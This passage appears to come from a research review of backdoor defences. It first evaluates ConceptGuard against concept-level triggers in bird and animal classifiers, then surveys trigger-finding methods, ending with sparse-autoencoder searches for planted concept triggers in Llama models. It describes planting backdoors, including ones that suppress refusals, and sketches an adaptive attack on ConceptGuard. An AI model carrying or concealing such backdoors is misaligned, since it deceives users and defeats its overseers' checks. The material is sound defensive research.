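| 8 | 17.70% | 30.92% | 35.27% | 51.72% | 9.90% | 5.87% |
| 9 | 15.23% | 25.35% | 24.13% | 31.35% | 7.49% | 9.96% |
| 10 | 10.22% | 19.33% | 25.87% | 43.93% | 3.73% | 5.15% |

Grouping lowered attack success in 46 of the 48 defended settings. The two exceptions, in bold, are both on AwA.

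Lai and colleagues write that attack success generally falls as the number of groups grows. This is roughly true on AwA from six groups upwards, but the trend is weak elsewhere. Across the six columns, adding one more group raised attack success in 17 of 42 cases. Against CAT+ on CUB at the 10% rate, five groups lowered attack success the most, and with ten groups it was still 44%.

The exceptions are on AwA, where four groups stop CAT+ almost completely but do nothing against CAT, while five groups stop most CAT attacks but do nothing against CAT+. The outcome could depend on which groups particular trigger concepts fall into. For instance, four groups might divide CAT's 17 concepts so that two classifiers each learn a strong backdoor. Dilution alone would predict a smoother decline in attack success, since each group's average share of the trigger shrinks as the number of groups grows.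 But an unlucky training run could also produce a spike like this.

A defender can't avoid the bad settings by trial and error, because measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger. A defender who chose four groups for AwA because four worked well on CUB would have had no protection against CAT. The average attack success over all eight group counts is a fairer guide for someone who has to pick a number without testing it. At the 5% rate, this average is 19% for CAT and 25% for CAT+ on CUB, and 18% and 21% on AwA.

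#### Trigger size and poisoning rate

Each cell below gives attack success on CUB without a defence, followed by attack success with four groups.

| Trigger size | CAT, 2% | CAT, 5% | CAT, 10% | CAT+, 2% | CAT+, 5% | CAT+, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14.0 → 12.3% | 24.1 → 11.5% | 38.1 → 27.6% | 38.9 → 21.7% | 57.6 → 34.5% | 68.5 → 44.7% |
| 15 | 11.9 → 10.0% | 23.0 → 10.9% | 38.7 → 30.5% | 32.0 → 14.7% | 41.6 → 38.5% | 47.3 → 43.8% |
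| 17 | 25.1 → 3.9% | 46.7 → 16.7% | 61.3 → 20.3% | 49.2 → 31.9% | 58.3 → 38.9% | 71.2 → 31.2% |
| 20 | 30.3 → 15.3% | 44.7 → 11.6% | 60.5 → 38.5% | 72.4 → 11.8% | 89.7 → 17.2% | 92.4 → 34.2% |
| 23 | **20.4 → 23.3%** | 32.5 → 25.6% | **47.0 → 48.2%** | 87.4 → 22.4% | 91.7 → 42.4% | 86.9 → 40.5% |

With 23 trigger concepts, CAT did slightly better with the defence than without it at two of the three poisoning rates (from 20.42% to 23.28% and from 47.02% to 48.2%). The defence also made little difference to CAT+ with 15 concepts at the higher poisoning rates.

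The 20-concept trigger in the main experiment is an unusually good case for ConceptGuard. At the 5% rate, CAT+ succeeded 17% of the time with 20 concepts, but 34% to 42% of the time with the other four trigger sizes.

CAT+ adds concepts to its trigger one by one, and its published pseudocode doesn't use the poisoning rate, so its 23-concept trigger should be the 20-concept trigger plus three more. At a 5% poisoning rate, those three concepts barely changed attack success without a defense, but raised it from 17% to 42% against ConceptGuard. Perhaps they were in a group that had previously contained few trigger concepts.

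That explanation doesn't fit the next row up, where increasing the trigger from 17 to 20 concepts lowered attack success against ConceptGuard from 39% to 17%. Adding trigger concepts can't reduce the number of affected groups or any group's share of the trigger. Neither isolation nor dilution predicts the drop, so either training noise is large or another factor is involved.

Attack success also rose with the poisoning rate, from 12% at a 2% rate to 34% at 10%, with the same 20 CAT+ concepts and presumably the same four groups. One likely reason is that the false labels reach every classifier and may push all of them towards the target class. At the 10% rate, the ensemble misclassified about a quarter of ordinary images. Lai and colleagues don't report how often it assigned those images to the target class, so the size of this effect is unknown.

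#### How much could be noise

Some of the failures are too small to show that grouping strengthens an attack. The usual CUB test set has about 5,800 images and the AwA test set has 18,670, so the rises from 47.0% to 48.2% on CUB and from 48.2% to 48.8% on AwA could be due to chance in which images were tested. The rises from 20.4% to 23.3% and from 63.8% to 67.5% are probably too large for that.

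Training adds more randomness, but how much is unknown because each setting has a single reported result. Other defences vary a lot between runs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and repeated one experiment ten times for each of several methods. They used the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half.

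If ConceptGuard behaves similarly, any single cell in these tables is weak evidence. The safest conclusion about the four failures is that grouping gave no protection in those runs. The broad pattern is more reliable because dozens of separate settings show a reduction.

### Do related concepts have similar names?

Lai and colleagues list the reliance on names as a limitation. They write that relevant concepts may not be close in meaning, especially in complex or specialised fields. "Relevant" could refer to three different relations between concepts:

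- their names are similar;
- they tend to appear in the same images;
- an attacker would put them in the same trigger.

ConceptGuard measures how similar concepts' names are, but whether grouping isolates the trigger depends on which concepts the attacker combines. Co-occurrence in images might link name similarity to the attacker's choice, since concepts that often appear together could make a less conspicuous trigger.

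In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) studied which concepts appear together. They represented each concept as a list with one entry per training image, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, so two concepts are close if they are present in mostly the same images. Birds with grey wings, for example, tend to have grey tails. Concepts with unrelated names can also be close. In chest X-rays, lung lesions tend to appear with support devices, and in a dataset of coloured digits, each digit always appears in its own colour.

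Concepts with similar names can also be mutually exclusive. For one experiment, Raman and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues in splitting the 112 CUB concepts into 28 groups of mutually exclusive concepts. "Wing color is grey" and "wing color is black" are alternatives, whereas "wing color is grey" and "tail color is grey" often occur together. Both pairs have a similarity of 0.75 when measured by word counts.

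A single similarity score can't express this difference. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model that stores three scores for each pair of concepts. One measures whether the two tend to be present or absent together, one whether the presence of the first supports the presence of the second, and one whether they tend not to appear together. The second score can be high in one direction and low in the other, whereas cosine similarity is the same in both.

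Some evidence supports the name-based approach. When Raman and colleagues clustered concepts by the images they appear in, concepts with similar meanings ended up next to each other. But they judged this by looking at diagrams and didn't measure how closely such clusters match clusters based on names. That comparison would take little work because it needs only the concept names and labels.

#### Grouping by images instead of names

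A defender could group concepts by the images they share. Raman and colleagues' results suggest using the concept labels for this rather than a trained network's internal representations. On CUB, concepts' three nearest neighbours overlapped by 1% to 3% across training runs for two popular kinds of learned concept representation. Neighbours computed from the labels stayed the same because they don't depend on a training run. Flipping 1% of the labels and adding noise to the images left 97% of the label-based neighbours unchanged.

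A backdoor isn't random noise, though. Take two unrelated concepts, each present in 10% of clean images. If an attacker sets both to one in 5% of the examples, the share of images with the first concept that also have the second rises from 10% to about 41%:

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.41$$

If a defender grouped concepts by shared images, the attack would tend to put its own trigger concepts in the same group. This could help isolate the trigger, but it would also give the attacker some control over the groups. The defender would then have to either give up the existing proof, which requires fixed groups, or compute the groups from labels they trust.

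#### What attackers combine

Neither relation helps much in predicting which concepts CAT and CAT+ combine, though the combinations could still overlap somewhat with names by accident. For example, if the target species has an unusual bill, several bill concepts might score highly in CAT+.

The overlap would have to be strong. If each of the 28 mutually exclusive sets held four concepts, twenty trigger concepts drawn at random from the 112 would come from about 15 sets. Even a defender who kept every set intact would find trigger concepts spread throughout the list.

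### Experiments that could settle the question

Isolation and dilution make different predictions about things that Lai and colleagues could have measured but didn't report.

| Measurement | Prediction if isolation does the work | Prediction if dilution does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trigger concepts in each group | Nearly all in one group | Some in every group |
| Attack success against each group classifier | High for one, close to zero for the others | Moderate for all |
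| Attack success with random groups of the same sizes | Much higher than with name-based groups | About the same or lower |

The first measurement is a count of the trigger concepts in each group, so it needs no training. The second uses classifiers the team has already trained. The comparison with random groups takes more compute, because each new division of the CUB concepts requires training four more models. It would need several random divisions, since a single one could give an unusually good or bad result. The random groups should also match the name-based ones in size, because a larger group picks up more trigger concepts by chance.

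These measurements might show that grouping isolates the trigger in some cases but not in others. On AwA, for instance, the four-group defence could isolate the CAT+ trigger but split the CAT trigger as badly as possible.

#### An attacker who knows the groups

Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the defences they reviewed were tested against an adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack around the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. They recommend that every evaluation include such a test. Lai and colleagues didn't test ConceptGuard this way, and the CAT attacks came out before it.

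Such an attacker could rerun the clustering to guess the groups. Against four groups, they could choose a target class with a low number, so that it wins ties, and run the CAT+ selection separately inside two groups to get ten trigger concepts from each. Every poisoned example would then teach each of those groups' classifiers a complete trigger. Their two votes would be enough, whatever the other two classifiers predicted. A comparable attack on TextGuard more than doubled the success rate.

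#### Simple attacks and settings that carry over

A defence that handles strong attacks can still fail on weak ones, so adaptive attacks aren't the only gap. When Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences, one left BadNets, the oldest attack in the set, with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. They therefore recommend testing weak attacks as well as strong ones. Similarly, ConceptGuard didn't reduce a fairly weak attack that used the 23-concept CAT trigger at a 2% poisoning rate.

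They also recommend checking that a defence's settings work on more than one dataset. In their tests, they kept each method's default settings, and many defences that did well on handwritten digits failed on ImageNet. They acknowledge that this probably underestimates some methods, which might have worked with better settings. ConceptGuard has separate settings for its two datasets, and four groups would have been a bad choice on AwA.

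Lai and colleagues report how ConceptGuard affects accuracy when there is no attack. This is recommended, but most of the papers in the review don't discuss it.

Abad and colleagues also criticise the field for testing mostly attacks that change labels. The clean-label variant of CAT would also be useful for testing ConceptGuard, because it puts no false class labels into any group. If a group contained no trigger concepts, its classifier's votes could then change only because of random variation in training. On CUB, the attacker would have only about 30 training images of one species to work with, so the experiment would probably need a dataset with fewer and larger classes.

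## From disagreement between groups to a located trigger

ConceptGuard can classify a triggered image correctly without anyone learning that there was a trigger. In the olive-eyes example, the user sees only "frigatebird". The backdoor stays in the eye classifier and the poisoned examples stay in the training data. To remove them, a defender has to find out that a backdoor exists, which group it affects and which concepts set it off.

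| Achievement | What the defender gains | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoting the trigger | A correct answer | The vote gives the right label for triggered images |
| Detecting a backdoor | A reason to distrust the data | The votes follow a pattern that clean ensembles rarely produce |
| Naming the affected group | One classifier to drop or retrain | One classifier sends triggered images to the target class and the others don't |
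| Naming the trigger concepts | A way to find the poisoned examples | Changing those concepts turns the target answer on and off |

Lai and colleagues show only that clean classifiers can outvote backdoored ones. They don't identify which group classifiers learned the backdoor or propose a rule for raising an alarm. A defender could build such a rule by recording every classifier's vote. Since a trigger affects the same groups on every image that contains it, evidence against a classifier would add up across images.

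### Telling a backdoor from ordinary mistakes

Disagreement between the classifiers is weak evidence of a trigger, because group classifiers make many mistakes. Under attack, the four CUB classifiers each got between 23% and 28% of clean images wrong. In a batch of 1,000 clean photographs, at least 280 would therefore get a wrong vote from one or more classifiers, and adding ten triggered images would hardly change that total.

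It is more useful to look at which species the wrong votes name. Suppose the batch has five photographs of each species, and a classifier gets a quarter of them wrong and spreads its mistakes evenly over the 199 wrong species. The number of photographs that it wrongly assigns to any given species, such as "grebe", is then on average

$$\frac{995 \times 0.25}{199} = 1.25$$

If the batch also contains ten triggered photographs of ten different species, and the affected classifier labels them all "grebe", the count for "grebe" rises to about 11. The highest count among the 200 species would usually be about five by chance, and it would reach ten less than once in 5,000 batches.

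Ordinary mistakes tend to occur between similar species. CUB contains several species of gull, and a classifier that can't tell them apart might assign ten photographs of other gulls to one species even without a backdoor. So a defender should also count how many species the misclassified photographs come from. Ten mistakes are suspicious if they involve a pelican, a hummingbird and eight other unrelated birds, but not if they involve three kinds of gull. If nobody knows the true species, the defender can use the ensemble's vote instead, as long as the attack hasn't corrupted that vote.

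The false labels are another source of uneven mistakes. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 300 CUB training images are falsely labelled as the target class, compared with about 30 real images of that species. If these labels make all the classifiers favour the target class, that bias could reveal the backdoor and its target class, but not the affected group. Identifying the group would require one classifier to choose the target class much more often than the others do, which wouldn't happen if dilution had given each of them a similar share of the trigger.

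### When no triggered image arrives

Comparing votes can't expose the trigger if none of the images contain it. Without the trigger, an affected classifier behaves much like the others, and the four CUB classifiers lost similar amounts of accuracy under attack. A defender could compare votes on a million such images and find at most a bias caused by the false labels. An attacker who uses the trigger once would add one odd vote to thousands of ordinary mistakes.

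A defender who trained the ensemble can also get triggered inputs from the poisoned training examples. In the main CUB experiment, the training set contains about 300 concept lists with the trigger inserted. The defender could feed these lists directly into the predictors. An affected predictor should output the target class, while the others should mostly output the bird's real species.

A classifier may have memorised the false labels of its own training examples, so the defender would need to train on one half of the data and test on the other. Another complication is that the predictors learned from the encoder's outputs, which may differ from the zeros and ones in the labels. Lai and colleagues don't run this check, so we don't know how well it would work.

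### Testing concepts by hand

A defender can also change concept values and see how the model's answer changes. Lai and colleagues already overwrite predicted concept values with triggers to measure attack success, but they don't use this technique to search for an unknown trigger. The procedures below are based on reasoning and have not been tested.

#### Starting from a suspicious image

Suppose the eye classifier labels a photograph "grebe" while the other classifiers label it "frigatebird". The defender replaces half of the eye group's values with those of a typical frigatebird. If the label changes to "frigatebird", the replaced half contained the trigger concept; otherwise, the trigger concept is in the other half. Repeating this narrows a group of 29 concepts to 15, 8, 4, 2 and then 1 in five tests.

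Grouping saves very few tests here, because repeatedly halving all 116 concepts of an undefended model would take only seven. But it helps identify a suspect classifier from the votes, and the other classifiers' outputs help in choosing which species' values to use as replacements.

Halving can fail if the trigger needs several concepts at once, because replacing either half may switch it off. The defender can instead go through the 29 concepts one at a time, replacing each value and undoing the change only if the answer is no longer "grebe". After 29 tests, the concepts that still have their suspicious values are enough to produce "grebe", and replacing any one of them would change the answer.

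The result may be smaller than the planted trigger, because a network can respond to only part of it. The result may also accurately describe a grebe, so the defender would have to check whether the photograph shows those features.

#### Starting with nothing

Without a suspicious image, the defender has to guess both the concepts and their values. The table gives the number of combinations if each value is zero or one. The group columns are for a trigger that is entirely in one group of 29.

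| Trigger size | One group | All four groups, one after another | 116 concepts without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 232 | 232 |
| 2 | 1,624 | 6,496 | 26,680 |
| 3 | 29,232 | 116,928 | 2,027,680 |
| 20 | about 10¹³ | about 4 × 10¹³ | about 10²⁸ |

Each combination needs testing on birds of many species to see whether their predictions all change to the same class. Searching for three concepts is practical because the encoder processes each photograph only once and the predictor is small. Grouping makes that search about 17 times shorter. Searching every possible 20-concept trigger is infeasible with or without groups.

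Setting a whole group to ones or zeros, as CAT does with its trigger concepts, would not show whether the group's predictor has a backdoor. The predictor receives no other information, so it would give the same answer for every bird even if it had no backdoor.

### Finding the poisoned examples

Older methods look for the poisoned training examples instead of the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored network reaches the same label in two ways. It labels a real speed-limit sign correctly from the sign's own features, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. This difference should be visible in the network's last hidden layer.

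The method trains a network on the suspect data and records one layer's output for every training example. It then takes the examples of one label at a time, compresses their outputs into fewer numbers and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. A further test decides whether either cluster is poisoned. The simplest test compares their sizes, because clean data tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster of their own. In the experiments, k-means separated poisoned from clean examples more than 99% of the time.

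A slower test removes a cluster, retrains the network and classifies the removed examples. The retrained network should mostly give legitimate examples their old label and poisoned ones the label of the class they came from.

Activation clustering helps a person see the trigger, but doesn't identify it on its own. When Chen and colleagues put the images from a suspicious "speed limit" cluster side by side, the images were plainly stop signs with a Post-it note on them.

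Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every example a score instead of forming clusters. For each label, they average the network's internal representations $R(x_i)$, subtract this average $\bar{R}$, and find the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most. The score is

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

Poisoned examples tend to lie far out in that direction. In one test, adding poisoned aeroplanes to the "bird" class of CIFAR-10 raised the main measure of variation from 1,194 to 1,613. The same scoring failed on raw pixels, because the trigger's signal becomes strong enough to find only through training.

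The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples of every label and retrains from scratch. If they expect up to 250 poisoned images, they remove 375 per label, or 3,750 over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, including at least 3,500 clean images. But the method often removed every poisoned example, and retraining brought the error rate on triggered images to within one percentage point of a clean network's.

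These methods have known gaps. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a clustering defence that separates clean and poisoned data poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as one pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues did find one-pixel triggers, so the result may depend on how a method measures separation. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to unpoisoned networks that still responded to trigger-like patterns. Sets with and without those patterns received overlapping scores. Researchers are still adapting spectral signatures to new uses. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of program code succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of only 1%.

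#### Using these methods on concept data

Neither method would work unchanged on the CUB attack. Both expect poisoned examples to be a minority within the target class, but here they make up about 91% of it, so a defender who discarded the smaller cluster would remove the clean examples.

A search for repeated patterns could also identify the trigger concepts, because the 300 false examples share the same trigger values. If a concept is present in 5% of birds, the probability that it would be absent from all 300 by chance is only about two in ten million ($0.95^{300}$). Someone with the training data could therefore probably recover most of the trigger by listing the concepts that hardly vary within the suspect class. This is also reasoning, but it needs only a table of concept labels, so it looks like a simpler way to find the trigger concepts than comparing group classifiers.

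### Reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (2019) works on a trained model and needs no poisoned data. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model assign clean images from other classes to that class. A planted patch should act as a shortcut, so the backdoor's target class should need an unusually small patch. The method flags a class when its patch size is below the median by more than twice the typical spread.

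Lai and colleagues ran it on a CUB model with a CAT backdoor of 20 concepts, a 10% poisoning rate and class 0 as the target. It flagged classes 16 and 44 but missed class 0, whose patch was slightly larger than the median. Across the 15 classes they report figures for, the largest patch was less than 4% bigger than the smallest, so no class had an obvious shortcut. If patch sizes followed a bell curve and the spread were scaled like a standard deviation, about five of the 200 classes would fall far enough below the median to be flagged by chance, so the two flags are probably noise.

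The failure makes sense because the training used no patch. Lai and colleagues conclude more broadly that standard defences fail against concept-level backdoors, but their evidence comes from one detector tested on one CAT model. They don't report trying activation clustering or spectral signatures.

A defender could adapt Neural Cleanse by searching for the smallest set of concept changes that sends every species to one class. The predictor's whole input is a list of concepts, so such a set exists for every class, with or without a backdoor. The search would work only if the backdoor's target class needed noticeably fewer changes than the other classes. That is plausible for a trigger of two or three concepts but doubtful for one of 20.

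### Tracing mistakes to concepts with gradients

Gradients can replace some of this trial and error. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a network's internal values would most improve its answer. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find concepts that a classifier wrongly relies on. In Waterbirds, one of the paper's datasets, 95% of the training waterbirds appear on a water background, so a network may learn to recognise the water.

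The method doesn't require named concepts. It cuts images into patches and breaks the network's response to them into a small number of recurring parts, ten for Waterbirds. One part might correspond to bird features and another to the sea. For each misclassified image, the method nudges the network's internal values towards the correct answer and records which parts switch on or off.

If the network relies on the sea, correcting a missed waterbird should switch the sea part on, and correcting a landbird that the network took for a waterbird should switch it off. The bias score of a part is

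$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_{FN} + E_{FP})$$

where $E_{FN}$ is the share of missed waterbirds for which the part switches on, minus the share for which it switches off, and $E_{FP}$ is the share of false waterbirds for which it switches off, minus the share for which it switches on. Suppose the nudge turns the sea part on for 15 of 20 missed waterbirds and off for one, which gives 0.7. If it also turns the part off for six of ten false waterbirds and on for none, that gives 0.6. The bias score is then 0.65, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use.

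On Waterbirds, parts above the threshold mostly responded to the background. Suppressing them raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 45.9% to 63.8%, without retraining. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen parts lowered it to 43.7%.

On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, suppression raised the equivalent figure from 43.4% to 53.8%. This is less convincing because random suppression gave results that varied widely around 45.4%. The parts it found were only weakly related to gender, the known bias, and seemed to reflect the shape and length of people's hair.

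False alarms are also possible. In unbiased networks trained on coloured digits, no part scored above 0.7, so some may have exceeded the threshold of 0.55.

Vitry and colleagues test natural correlations, not planted triggers. Their method also needs labelled images that the network gets wrong, so a backdoor would stay hidden unless those included triggered images. If a defender had such images, a concept bottleneck model would make the task easier because its concepts already have names. One gradient calculation would rank all 29 concepts in a suspect group by how strongly a small change in each would move the answer away from "grebe". The defender could then test the top few by hand.

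### Removing the backdoor after finding a trigger

Finding one trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for alternative triggers, which are different changes to an image that have the same effect. They averaged a network's internal features over triggered images ($\mu_{trig}$) and over clean ones ($\mu_{clean}$), and defined the backdoor direction as

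$$d = \frac{\mu_{trig} - \mu_{clean}}{\lVert \mu_{trig} - \mu_{clean} \rVert}$$

Moving the features of clean images along this direction gradually turned on the backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 network, the average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the way to those of triggered images. The team then searched for small pixel changes that produced the target label and moved the features along $d$.

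They applied two repair methods to backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to imitate a clean network. The table shows how often each kind of trigger still worked afterwards. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
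| White square (BadNets) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Faint overlaid picture (Blend) | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Different pattern per image (Input-Aware) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would think most of these repairs had worked. Abad and colleagues also retrained networks on triggered images with the correct labels. This stopped most of the original triggers, but alternative ones often remained highly effective.

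Some of that effectiveness may not come from the backdoor, because small changes tailored to a single image can push many ordinary networks towards almost any label. The study doesn't report how often the same search succeeds on clean networks, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, a standard search that did not use the backdoor direction also succeeded more than 96% of the time for three of the four attacks. Each alternative trigger is also tailored to one image, whereas an attacker can reuse a planted trigger on other images.

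Abad and colleagues argue that their finding makes detection easier, because a defender needs to find only one of many possible triggers. That is true only if the defender can tell such a trigger from an ordinary tailored change. They also found that changes designed to cause any mistake seldom led to the target class, so checking which class these changes lead to can miss a backdoor.

The study covers only pixel triggers, but a similar problem could arise with concepts. A predictor trained on a 20-concept trigger might respond to just 15 of those concepts, or to other concepts with a similar effect on its hidden layer. If a defender corrects a group classifier's output only for the combination they found, other combinations could still activate the backdoor.

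A safer approach would be to use the trigger to find and remove the poisoned examples, then retrain every group classifier from scratch, since all the classifiers were trained on false labels. If the defender had found nearly all the poisoned examples, the new classifiers would have no backdoor to learn. A defender who has only the finished model can't do this and has to look for the trigger inside the network.

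## Finding a trigger concept inside a language model

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer updates these numbers, and the last layer predicts the next token. If the model represents the concept "fruit", it usually does so through a pattern across many of these numbers. The model has no layer of named concepts to inspect, so a defender who wants to know whether fruit is a trigger first has to extract concepts from the activations.

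### Reading and changing activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few more readable parts, called features. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines it with two equations:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(r - b)\big), \qquad \hat{r} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

Here $r$ is the list of activations for one token, and $z$ is a much longer list with one entry per feature. The function $\sigma$ keeps most entries of $z$ at zero, and training makes the reconstruction $\hat{r}$ as close as possible to $r$. Each feature has a direction, the pattern of numbers it adds to the reconstruction when active. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, often with another language model's help. A feature that responds to "mango" and "orchard" might get the label "fruit".

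A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Adding the direction of the fruit feature should make the model respond as if the prompt had mentioned fruit. If fruit sets off a backdoor, adding this direction should set it off too. A defender can therefore work backwards from the planted behaviour, by finding a vector that produces it and checking which features that vector resembles.

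### Searching backwards from a known reply

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained three versions to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt involved certain concepts. To make the training prompts, they had a language model rewrite ordinary requests around the trigger concept while avoiding obvious words such as "fruit". For example, a request about configuring a cloud service became a question about managing energy in a "cosmic framework". This encouraged the models to learn the concept instead of a keyword.

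| Model | Trigger | Fixed reply | Reply rate without trigger | Reply rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-Refusal | Fruit | Won't answer because it doesn't like fruit | 1% | 91% |
| Snow-Fruit | Fruit and snow sports together | Snow and fruit don't mix | 1% | 96% |
| Astrology | Astrology and prophetic language together | The user shouldn't rely on pseudoscience | 0% | 91% |

The rates come from 100 held-out prompts of each kind. The team changed only the second half of each model's layers, so that an existing autoencoder for an earlier layer would still work.

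The search needs the fixed reply and a set of prompts without the trigger. The simplest method, SAE-Attribution, calculates how the activations would have to change to make the reply more likely, and averages this change over all the prompts. Each feature's score is the dot product of this average and the feature's direction. Suppose the activations had only two numbers and the average change was (0.6, −0.2). A fruit feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, and a weather feature with direction (0, 1) would score −0.2, so fruit would be the better candidate.

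A second method, Supervised SAE-MELBO, learns a steering vector made of a few features:

$$\min_{v} \; L(Dv) + \lambda \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The list $v$ gives the amount of each feature to add, $D$ holds the feature directions, and $L$ measures how unlikely the known reply is under steering. The last term penalises large amounts, which pushes most entries of $v$ towards zero. Results depended heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$, which the team adjusted by hand.

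Both methods found the triggers in the toy models. For Fruit-Refusal, SAE-Attribution's two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. For Snow-Fruit, SAE-Attribution first found snow, then found fruit once the team used prompts that already mentioned snow. Supervised SAE-MELBO put both concepts among the top three features of its first vector.

In a blind test, Hua designed and trained the Astrology model, and Qin had to find its trigger knowing only the reply. Qin's search produced eight leading features. One label was about astrological signs and another mentioned divine guidance, but others were about medical conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts with different combinations of these features, checked which prompts produced the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology with divination-like language. Hua later wrote that getting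 from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes.

The replies made the search somewhat easier, because the fruit model's reply names its trigger and "pseudoscience" strongly hints at astrology. A reader of the post pointed out that the fruit features might come from the words "I don't like fruit" instead of the trigger. Qin and colleagues still found fruit features when they searched with only "I won't answer", but the model had learned those words as the start of the full sentence. A better test would use a model trained to give a reply entirely unrelated to the trigger.

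Hua described one attempt that came close. The team trained a model to give vague advice when a prompt mentioned working from home and slow wifi. Qin found prompts that set off the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. Hua gave this result little weight because the training hadn't gone as planned.

### Where the search failed

Qin and colleagues also tried two more realistic settings. In the first, they trained Llama on invented documents about a study that found people with peanut allergies could no longer safely eat bananas. The model then warned people with peanut allergies about bananas. The team searched with the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas", hoping to find features about peanuts.

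SAE-Attribution found features for food safety and gluten, but also for thunderstorms and programming code, and none of its top features concerned peanuts. Supervised SAE-MELBO learned four vectors. None of their top features concerned peanuts either, but the vectors did push the model to talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies. Someone reading the steered replies might therefore have spotted the trigger, even though the feature labels didn't reveal it. The team also notes that one could simply ask this model who should avoid bananas, though this probably wouldn't work on a model with a concealed bias.

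The second setting used the Llama model with no added training. The team took 14 versions of the request "Name two moons", used "Phobos and Deimos" as the known reply, and looked for features about Mars. SAE-Attribution ranked a feature about Martian minerals in its top ten at one of the three layers tested. Other features in that top ten concerned punishment, clothing and waste. Supervised SAE-MELBO learned vectors that made the model name Phobos and Deimos, but none of their top ten features concerned Mars. A similar search for Descartes, starting from "I think, therefore I am", also failed.

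Qin and colleagues suggest several reasons:

- The search used one exact wording, and a model might naturally phrase its warning about bananas differently.
- The autoencoder came from the original Llama, and training on the banana documents changed every layer. This can't explain the failure on moons, where the model was unchanged.
- The method assumes that a few features are enough to produce the reply. The team hadn't checked whether adding Mars features would make the model name the moons at all.
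- Real associations may be harder to trace than a fixed reply to a planted concept.

They couldn't tell which reason mattered most, and they have stopped working on the problem. The toy results show that searching activations can recover a trigger concept, but those results come from three models with unusually helpful replies.

### The planted behaviour has to be known

All of these successes required knowing what the backdoor does. When Qin and colleagues instead searched for any vector with a large effect on later layers, they couldn't reliably recover even the fruit trigger.

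Not knowing the backdoor's target is a much bigger obstacle for a language model than for a classifier. Neural Cleanse can try each of a bird classifier's 200 labels in turn, but a language model can write almost anything, so a defender has to guess which behaviour to look for. Sometimes a reasonable guess is possible. For example, a company might worry that its model writes insecure code after deployment, without knowing which cues the model uses to detect that it has been deployed.

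Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further in a 2026 post on data poisoning, arguing that defending against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim. Models already contain countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" reliably change the language a model responds in. A search for any such rule would therefore raise many false alarms. A well-made backdoor also leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

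Knowing the aim wasn't enough to find the trigger in their own tests either. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and some of these backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests. The direction that a model uses for refusal didn't help to find the trigger, because its size was nearly the same in backdoored and clean models. Two gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, because they found other text that also stopped the model from refusing. A method that also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights behind refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

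*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Abad and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers. An investigator who finds a prompt that produces the planted behaviour may therefore not know which concept the attacker chose.

### Do triggered prompts stand apart?

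A defender might not need to know what the backdoor does if triggered prompts produce unusual activations. Activation clustering relies on this in image classifiers, and some evidence suggests it also happens in language models.

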